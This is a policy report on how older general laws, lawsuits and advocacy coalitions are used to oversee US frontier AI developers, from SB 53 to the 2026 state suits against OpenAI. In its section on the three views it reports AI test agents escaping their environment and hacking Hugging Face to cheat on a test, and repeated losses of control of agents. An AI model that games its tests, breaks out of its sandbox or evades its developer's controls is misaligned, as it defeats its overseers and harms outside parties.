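# Using charity, consumer, labor and corporate law to oversee AI developers, and the coalitions that do it

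## How general law came to be used on AI developers

Most of the law that applies to American AI companies is older than they are. Charity law limits what directors may do with a nonprofit's assets. Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, labor law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and corporate law sets out what directors owe to shareholders. State attorneys general (AGs, the states' chief legal officers), consumer groups, child-safety groups, unions, shareholders and safety advocates now use these laws to question and restrain AI developers, often in alliances whose members agree on little else. But legislators wrote none of these laws to stop an AI system from helping someone make a weapon, or to prevent what safety researchers call loss of control, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer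 can't stop it in time.

The *indirect route* means overseeing AI developers through laws or alliances whose stated purpose is something other than AI safety. *Direct safety law* means statutes intended to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. People take the indirect route largely because there is still rather little direct safety law.

### The companies, and the law written for them

The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a model is at the frontier only while it matches or exceeds the best models of the day. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

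California was the first state to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required these developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, test them for safety and undergo a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the next round of bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that legislators had turned from liability to transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed the California bill, SB 53, in September 2025. By then legislators had weakened that bill too, under lobbying from the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

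SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers from retaliation. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, but much smaller incidents can be reportable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions include cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls, which is about as close as any American statute comes to naming loss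 of control. Only the state's AG can sue a developer that breaks the publication and reporting duties, for up to $1 million per violation.

New York followed with its RAISE Act. On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, which Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes as modeled on the other two. Illinois went further by requiring yearly LLM audits, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Otherwise the three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

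California law sets no standard that a model must meet before release, as Felix Moses notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), a survey of the state's legislation written for an online forum. Two newer California laws deal with auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations by mid-November on mandatory outside verification, auditors placed inside the companies, and kill switches. Any resulting bill would ordinarily take effect the following January. Meanwhile, much depends on how the agencies carry out SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects their choices to matter well outside California.

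The federal government has no comparable statute. It has Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in the order authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that major developers could decline to take part. It also saw the order as continuing a shift of federal attention from AI safety to AI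 security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, and said it was doing so at the government's request. It could not launch the model broadly until the administration approved in July. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he was still asking which models the framework covers. Conner is a critic of the administration, and two episodes in one month are weak evidence of an established system. But OpenAI's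 statement leaves little doubt that companies now treat a request from Washington almost as an instruction.

Just Security, a legal analysis site, argued in June that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The Commerce Department relied on an existing statute by using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong foreign hands. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the department had used the controls "to do something they were not designed for". So the most forceful restraint that anyone in the United States had yet put on a frontier model also came through general law.

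In September the White House tried agreement instead. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In December the signatories agreed to a schedule (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. By January 31, 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent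 board committee to review compliance.

A company that breaks the accord violates no safety law, but it does break a public promise to customers, investors and others. Some of what developers publish under SB 53 also amounts to public promises. Consumer and securities law have long dealt with false promises.

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

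- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

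Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, and Trump signed it immediately, they would not bind anyone before the summer of 2028.

The state statutes have always faced the threat of preemption, meaning displacement by federal law. In June a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte announced a successor bill in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of the three December bills would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The states have also prepared for federal rules. All three frontier laws let a developer meet some of its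 duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

The June draft would have spared state laws of "general applicability", as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, while probably overriding the three frontier statutes. A state consumer protection act that applies to both car dealers and chatbots would have survived. An advocate in 2026 who wanted a tool that Congress was unlikely to take away therefore had reason to prefer the older general laws, even though the new statutes were better targeted at AI developers.

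### Who can act under older law

Five kinds of actor can bring general law to bear on a developer, and they differ in what they can get.

| Actor | Main law | What they can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Consumer protection; supervision of charities | Documents and testimony before any suit; penalties for each violation; injunctions; negotiated agreements | Staff, budget and political will |
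| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and compulsory reports; orders to stop; long-running settlements | Little power to fine a first offense |
| Private plaintiffs | Consumer law, product liability, contract | Damages; injunctions; documents once a case is under way | Standing |
| Employees | Labor and whistleblower law | Reinstatement and back pay; an agency's investigation | Remedies mostly repair harm to the worker |
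| Shareholders | Corporate and securities law | Company records; damages; changes in governance | They must own shares, and many developers have sold none to the public |

Documents are often the most valuable thing a lawsuit or investigation produces. Private plaintiffs get them through discovery, when each side must hand over documents and testimony, which usually starts in earnest only after a judge has declined to dismiss the case. State consumer statutes generally let an attorney general demand documents and sworn answers before suing, to find out whether there is a case at all. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power. It can also order companies to file special reports on their practices without suspecting them of anything, which private litigants cannot do. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about how they test companion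 chatbots for harm to children.

Penalties depend heavily on how courts count violations. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a broad statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, allows public prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court treated each of a million users as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, although judges have wide discretion and seldom impose penalties near that size. The FTC has less power here than its reputation suggests. It can generally fine a company only for breaking an existing order or rule, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the power it had relied on to recover consumers' money directly in federal court. Its independence on AI is also in some doubt, because Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the December dates with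 the developers.

Most safety advocates would like an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, but private plaintiffs have trouble getting one. To sue in federal court they need standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A parent whose child came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot can show that, but someone who fears that next year's model will escape its developer's control probably cannot. State courts are sometimes more generous, but since 2004 a private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property. An AG suing for the state does not have to meet such a test, so advocates who lack standing put much of their effort into persuading AGs to act.

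Most of these cases end in an agreement. Because the company consents, a court may approve terms that it could not have ordered after a trial. If the company then breaks those terms, the AG can return to the same court without proving the original case. AGs can also negotiate without suing, as those of California and Delaware did before OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, which left a nonprofit foundation in control of a for-profit company.

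### Venues, frames and coalitions

Much of political science's vocabulary for this sort of maneuver comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which studies how American policy on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other matters could stay fixed for decades and then change in a few years. The book defines a *venue* as an institution with the authority to decide a matter, such as a court, a legislature or an attorney general's office. Each issue also has a *policy image*, more commonly called a *frame*, which describes what is wrong and whose concern it is. Nuclear power was a matter for a friendly federal commission when it was described as cheap energy, but it became one for courts, state utility regulators and a different set of congressional committees when it was described as a danger to people living nearby.

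*Venue shopping* is the practice of taking a dispute to the institution most likely to decide it favorably. It normally requires a new frame. A charity regulator, for example, has authority over "misused charity" but not over "catastrophic risk". When one venue is blocked, Baumgartner and Jones would expect the losing side to look for another and redescribe its complaint to fit. They would also expect change to come in bursts, because a first success in a new venue draws attention, the attention brings in other institutions, and an arrangement that looked immovable can then fall apart quickly. Companies shop for venues too. A developer that doesn't want to be regulated by fifty state legislatures can ask Congress to preempt them.

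Paul Sabatier set out the *advocacy coalition framework* in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. An advocacy coalition is made up of people and groups, inside and outside government, who share core beliefs about a policy and coordinate over years. Sabatier thought coalitions should be studied over at least about a decade. Their deep convictions about human nature or the role of the state hardly ever change, their core positions on a given policy change slowly, and the details (which agency, what penalty, how many audits) are open to bargaining.

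On this account, a coalition that finds one venue blocked gives up details but keeps its core beliefs. It will use other venues if they are available, with the same people and much the same goals. Major change requires an outside shock, such as an economic crisis, a change of government or a decision by a higher authority. The framework also implies that a *mixed coalition*, in which groups with different interests or ideologies unite behind one demand, has no shared core beliefs to hold it together once that demand is met or lost. Political scientists have since tested how such alliances fare.

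Newsom's veto of SB 1047 offers some support for each theory. The bill's successor dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but kept the principle that developers owe the public an account of severe risks, as Sabatier would have predicted. The challenges to OpenAI's nonprofit status and the suits over chatbots and children fit Baumgartner and Jones better, because they took complaints about the same companies to officials who had never needed a view on AI safety.

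### The states and the tobacco companies

The best-known American example of using general law where no specific statute existed is the states' litigation against cigarette makers in the 1990s. Congress had required warning labels and little else. Smokers and their families had sued for four decades and won almost nothing. The companies argued that smokers had chosen to smoke, and juries tended to agree. In the one case where a jury awarded damages, $400,000 in 1988, an appeals court threw the award out.

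In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued tobacco companies for the money the state had spent treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiff was the state rather than a smoker, the argument about personal choice lost much of its force. Moore also filed in a chancery court, where a judge would decide the case without a jury. Some forty states eventually brought their own suits, using a mixture of consumer protection, antitrust and other theories. Minnesota pressed hardest for documents and obtained more than 30 million pages, including research showing how much the companies had long known about nicotine and disease.

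The AGs and the companies first reached a national settlement in 1997, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill died in the Senate in June 1998. That November they signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which did not need Congress. The largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years; the other four had already settled. The companies also stopped advertising with billboards and cartoon characters and closed their main lobbying organization, the Tobacco Institute. A court probably could not have ordered all of that after a trial.

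The tobacco suits are a partly encouraging precedent for AI. States used general law to obtain money, documents and advertising limits from cigarette companies, but no regulator gained authority over cigarettes themselves through the suits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration lacked that authority, and Congress granted it only in 2009. Because the payments rose and fell with cigarette sales, the states also gained a financial interest in the industry's survival. The attorneys general were suing over deaths that epidemiologists had counted for decades, and over the resulting hospital bills. Suits over chatbots and children also concern injuries that identifiable people have already suffered, but loss of control over AI, at the scale that most worries safety advocates, has not yet caused costs that a state could sue to recover.

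### Dates

- **September 29, 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI.
- **October 28, 2025:** OpenAI completes its recapitalization after talks with the AGs of California and Delaware.
- **June 2, 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department applies export controls to two Anthropic models.
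- **July 6, 2026:** Illinois becomes the third state with a frontier AI law.
- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- **October 14, 2026:** Eight state AGs sue OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June.
- **November 12, 2026:** Public Citizen and other nonprofits sue five AI developers in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices.

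## Three views on using laws not written for AI safety

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. They were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

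After the hack, attorneys general turned to consumer protection law. The legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called for stronger government action and, in the meantime, an agreement among the companies. OpenAI asked for rules that would also cover its competitors. These responses match the three main positions on using laws not written for AI safety, which are to use existing law, to ask for safety rules openly, or to keep regulation out of the courts. Some groups hold more than one position. Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53 and also filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's charity-law case against OpenAI.

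### Use the law that exists

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, took this position well before the hack. In January 2025 he issued two legal advisories and announced that "existing California laws apply to both the development and use of AI" (reprinted in National Law Review's *California Attorney General Issues Two Advisories Summarizing Law Applicable to AI*, 2025). In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its testing. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's dangerous experiments, which would apply equally well to a chemical plant.

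The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, holds that "No law has an AI exemption." Its *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) makes that statement and urges other states to follow Florida's example. Tech Justice Law, a firm of public-interest litigators that represents families suing chatbot companies, takes a similar position. In *Ensuring AI Safety*, it argues that if the law would forbid a person to do something, no company should escape that law "simply because the harm is mediated through software". On this view, a company has to show why it deserves an exemption. It might cite the First Amendment, since developers have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Tech Justice Law spends much of its effort contesting that argument.

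A second attraction of existing laws is speed, because the staff, powers and precedents are already in place. In early August, within weeks of the hack, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Eight states sued in October. On the same day, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals. None of these actions needed a vote by a legislature, whereas most duties under the SAFE AI Act could not bind a developer before the summer of 2028.

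Some plaintiffs turn to older laws because they see no other option. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident explained that he had worked with state senators on AI bills, but the bills died soon after being introduced, and the Trump administration was rolling back federal rules. He then sued OpenAI.

Enforcers also value the power to compel answers, and Bonta's case is a good example. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would probably not have made that number public, because it exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law and its loss-of-control category covers only cases involving death or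 bodily injury. Although California has the country's first frontier AI law, the caption of Bonta's complaint over the state's first big frontier incident cites two much older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute.

The same complaint also shows how far a company can resist a subpoena. Bonta alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. All of this is one side's account, and OpenAI may define losing control differently. Enforcers would reply that when a company stonewalls a subpoena, that is a reason to sue, since a judge overseeing discovery can punish the company for withholding documents.

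The last part of the case is that attorneys general from both parties can use these laws. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others demanding safeguards for chatbots (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). A campaign that depends on one party loses its access when that party loses office, but Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one can both keep suing AI developers regardless of who is president.

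Advocates have tried to build similarly broad coalitions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. Its president, Tyler Whitmer, was a commercial litigator for more than 15 years, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) credits him with open letters that helped win concessions in OpenAI's restructuring. In 2026 LASST and 28 scholars and groups filed a brief defending a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The signers included EPIC, Encode AI, the Center for Humane Technology and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. xAI, the Musk company challenging the law, had argued that consumers have no real interest in the information. In a press release published by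 01net as *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know*, LASST cited the size of its coalition as evidence that they do.

The consumer group Public Citizen has gone furthest. Years ago, in a statement on Musk's lawsuit, its president, Robert Weissman, defended the idea behind OpenAI's founding, that society "can’t simply rely on for-profit corporations to develop and deploy AI responsibly". In November 2026, Public Citizen, an education fund, a child-safety group and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, as Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. In their complaint, the plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to civilization. They argue that no other industry may treat "its own development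 of unsafe products" as inevitable, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

An obvious objection to using these laws is that most of them are enforced only after harm has occurred. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell explained when this matters. Letting people sue works well where companies understand their own risks better than any regulator could. It also has low administrative costs, because no court or agency has to act until there is an accident. It works badly where victims may never identify who harmed them, or where the damage could exceed everything the company owns, since a company has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond its assets. Developers of frontier AI know far more than any agency about their unreleased models,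 which favors lawsuits, but some of them warn of disasters that no company could pay for, which counts against relying on lawsuits.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed reply. In *Liability for AI Harms*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution introduces him as arguing that liability law may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed that when a small accident carried a risk of a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of damage in a way that carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, so the court would add punitive damages of about that size, which would give the developer a reason to prevent the disaster.

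Weil's arithmetic is sound, but existing law limits punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the actual damages would satisfy the Constitution. Weil's example would need an award of a hundred times the actual damages. Judges or legislators would therefore have to change existing law before his way of using it could work.

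Public nuisance law allows earlier action, because a court can order a defendant to remove a continuing danger without waiting for the next injury. Both Bonta and the nonprofits rely on it, but neither has yet shown that a court will apply it to training an AI model.

### Ask for safety rules openly

Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53, Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and Daniel Didech wrote the Illinois law. In September 2026 the three published a joint letter about the hack, writing that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk "if researchers cannot reliably prevent their models from going rogue." But two months later Bonta dismissed the "science fiction fantasies" that press coverage had evoked and called the attack the foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

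The legislators were worried about a technology, while Bonta was worried about a company. Both accounts can be true, but they call for different remedies. If the cause was one company's carelessness, a penalty and better management might be enough. If even careful developers can't reliably control their models, the rules need to cover every developer, including those that have done nothing wrong yet. People who want open safety legislation fear that a series of lawsuits will lead the public to blame only carelessness. But Bonta's complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

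The eight state suits have a more mixed message. Zweifel-Keegan writes that children are the main starting point, but the attorneys general seem to have used the opportunity to add many other complaints. A juror would hear about agents escaping a test environment in the same case as unlicensed legal advice, misleading App Store ratings and chatbots that flatter their users.

Advocates of open legislation also think that general law targets the wrong conduct. In Arizona's suit, for example, one count concerns the test environments from which OpenAI's agents escaped. In Zweifel-Keegan's summary, the legal wrong is deception, because OpenAI failed to secure the environments and hid the resulting hacks from consumers. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy the law by admitting that its test environments leak. A company that had never promised to contain its models would have been harder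 to sue. If courts punish only broken safety promises, lawyers will advise their clients to promise less, and outsiders will know less about how developers work.

A safety statute can avoid this by imposing the duty directly. Illinois requires a yearly audit whether or not the developer has told anyone that its models are safe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks frontier developers' safety practices, told the Courthouse News podcast *Sidebar* that "the laws have not actually caught up". Successful suits under older law don't change that.

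Some safety researchers also argue for candor. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that advocates do better when they say plainly what frightens them. He thinks listeners notice embarrassment and conclude that the worry isn't serious. His evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from his own meetings with policymakers. But the practical case for candor doesn't depend on those meetings. Legislators can't write a rule against a danger nobody has described to them, and a group that spends years talking about other issues may surprise its allies when it raises the one it cares about.

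Many people who work on AI's present harms fear, in turn, that concern about extreme risks will draw attention away from those harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of their paper on the dangers of large language models answered that it was dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted attention on exploited workers, unlicensed use of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Unions have their own priorities. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, published principles for AI legislation that deal with matters such as bargaining rights, surveillance at work and retraining.

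The frontier statutes are a fair example for these groups to cite. None of the suicides behind the lawsuits against chatbot companies comes close to SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. A legislature could pass a law like SB 53 and tell voters it had dealt with AI while doing nothing for the families of the people who died.

Safety advocates worry that concern about child protection will crowd out concern about loss of control, and some ethics researchers worry that concern about loss of control will crowd out everything else. Both assume that public concern is a fixed quantity that campaigns must share. That may be false, and at least one set of survey experiments suggests that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms.

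The harder objection to asking openly for AI safety laws is that advocates have already asked and got little. SB 1047 was vetoed, and SB 53, which later passed, was much milder. Wiener, Bores and Didech partly concede the point in their letter, writing that AI's pace "is likely to exceed the current speed of government action". As a stopgap, they propose a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, which the companies would negotiate jointly and independent parties would verify. They insist that it would not replace legislation.

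They could also point out that weak statutes are followed by stronger ones. California's law had no audit requirement, and less than a year later Illinois passed one that did. That is faster than Sabatier's decade, though three states are a small sample. Each of those laws also leaves the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Do not regulate by lawsuit

This argument is older than modern AI and comes largely from the tobacco litigation. Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labor secretary, announced in 1999 that "the era of regulation through litigation has just begun". He meant it more or less as good news, but by January 2000 he was calling the government's suits against tobacco and gun companies "faux legislation".

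*Regulation through Litigation* (2002), a collection edited by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, took up the case in detail, with studies of cigarettes, guns, lead paint and other products. When an agency writes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and weigh costs against benefits, while lawyers negotiating a settlement do none of that. Viscusi's favorite example was the tobacco agreement. Because the payments rose with sales, the companies passed them on to smokers through higher prices. In effect, the states had imposed a cigarette tax that no legislature had passed. Arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who had represented three of those states.

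*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that judges without technical expertise could make pivotal decisions that steer AI development in unintended ways. It doubts that state attorneys general are much better equipped. It calls the suit over a teenager's death after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot "unquestionably warranted", but objects to using such suits to set standards for an industry whose safety practices are still changing.

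Viscusi's research on juries suggests a more specific danger. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave jury-eligible adults hypothetical cases about products that had killed people. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had analyzed the risk beforehand and weighed the cost of greater safety. Economists consider such analysis responsible, but jurors can see it as putting a price on lives. AI developers publish an unusual amount about how their products could cause disasters. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the nonprofits rely on warnings by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and by Musk. If those warnings become the main evidence against the companies that issue them, later developers will have a reason to stop issuing them, which should worry safety advocates as much as it worries the companies.

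The most common objection in Washington is that state laws would conflict with one another. President Trump called for "only One Rulebook" in December 2025, and the AI Frontiers commentary argues that fifty separate regimes would burden small developers more than large ones and that Congress should prevent them. Congress could do this by preempting state law, although the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

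The eight states suing OpenAI filed separately in their own courts, which Zweifel-Keegan interprets as an attempt to get local juries. But the states share counsel, and their complaints contain large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight juries could therefore reach different verdicts on much the same accusations.

A state court's order about training would affect people outside the state, because a company can sell a different chatbot in Iowa but trains each model once for everybody. In September 2026 Florida asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. If the judge grants it, a Florida court will set the terms on which people in Ohio and Japan get the next model. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and attorneys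 general would argue that this makes them accountable, but people outside Florida can't vote for Florida's.

Another objection is that a lawsuit binds only the company that loses or settles. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Those measures did not apply to its rivals, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt something similar, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). After Florida's motion, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri likewise said the company wanted to work with the states on "policies that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company".

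OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is correct. A developer that must slow down while its competitors don't will lose customers and staff to them, and the public may be no safer. But Meta's behavior also supports the case for litigation, because accepting a costly duty gave it a commercial reason to want everyone else to have the same one. A settlement with one firm can therefore add a wealthy supporter to the campaign for a general law.

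OpenAI also argues that these legal challenges help its competitors. In 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI’s competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". It meant Musk above all, who owned a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI on similar grounds. The letter doesn't show that the petitioners were acting for Musk, and that wouldn't affect the merits of their argument anyway. Still, the general concern is reasonable, because a competitor with standing can sue, and legal costs alone can do damage.

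The hardest objection for these critics to answer is that the industry-wide rule they prefer doesn't exist, and that companies have helped to prevent it. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others of calling for urgent preparation against AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. When OpenAI sponsored a ballot initiative on children's AI safety in California, a coalition that included EPIC (2026) asked it to withdraw. The coalition objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them. It's hard to credit a company's preference for general rules over lawsuits if the rule it drafts also restricts lawsuits.

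The critics' best reply is to offer an exchange in which developers that met an agreed safety standard would receive some protection from liability. The AI Frontiers commentary describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have offered this to developers who complied with third-party standards. The arrangement would reduce the role of juries but put a standard in their place, and some advocates of safety legislation might accept it if the standard were demanding enough. Preemption alone would serve the critics' own aims much less well. Under the June House draft, states would have kept the consumer statutes they were already suing under and probably lost the statutes that set out in advance what developers must do, which would have meant more regulation by lawsuit.

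### The questions that divide them

Much of the danger that safety advocates describe arises inside a company, while it trains and tests models it has not released. Charity, labor and securities law touch that work only indirectly, and consumer law usually concerns products and the claims sellers make about them. Bonta's suit is the clearest test so far of whether existing laws reach this conduct, because it concerns unreleased models. If a court lets the case proceed on the theory that reckless testing is itself an unfair practice or a public nuisance, the objection that general law covers the wrong conduct will be much weaker. If only the claims about misleading statements survive, the objection will look right.

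The views also differ on whether the remedies would bind. The eight states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Nobody currently knows how to certify that, and judges usually fit an injunction to the violation they have found. A settlement would more likely contain reporting duties and an outside monitor. Their usefulness depends on whether they cover future models, how long they last, and whether the attorney general's successor will pay people to check compliance. Enforcers can accept a modest remedy from one company as a start, but the critics consider that the worst outcome because it burdens one company while its rivals carry on.

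Whether mixed coalitions hold together matters most to people who would use existing law, because the breadth of these coalitions is one of their main arguments. Child-safety groups and privacy groups can sign the same brief about disclosing training data, but they have often fought over online age checks, which several of the state suits would encourage. A coalition might also break up as soon as a company offers one member what it wants. For instance, OpenAI could agree to strict protections for teenagers, and the attorneys general who cared mainly about teenagers might then drop the demands about self-improving models. Political scientists have studied how often this happens on other issues, and their findings help in judging how much the breadth is worth.

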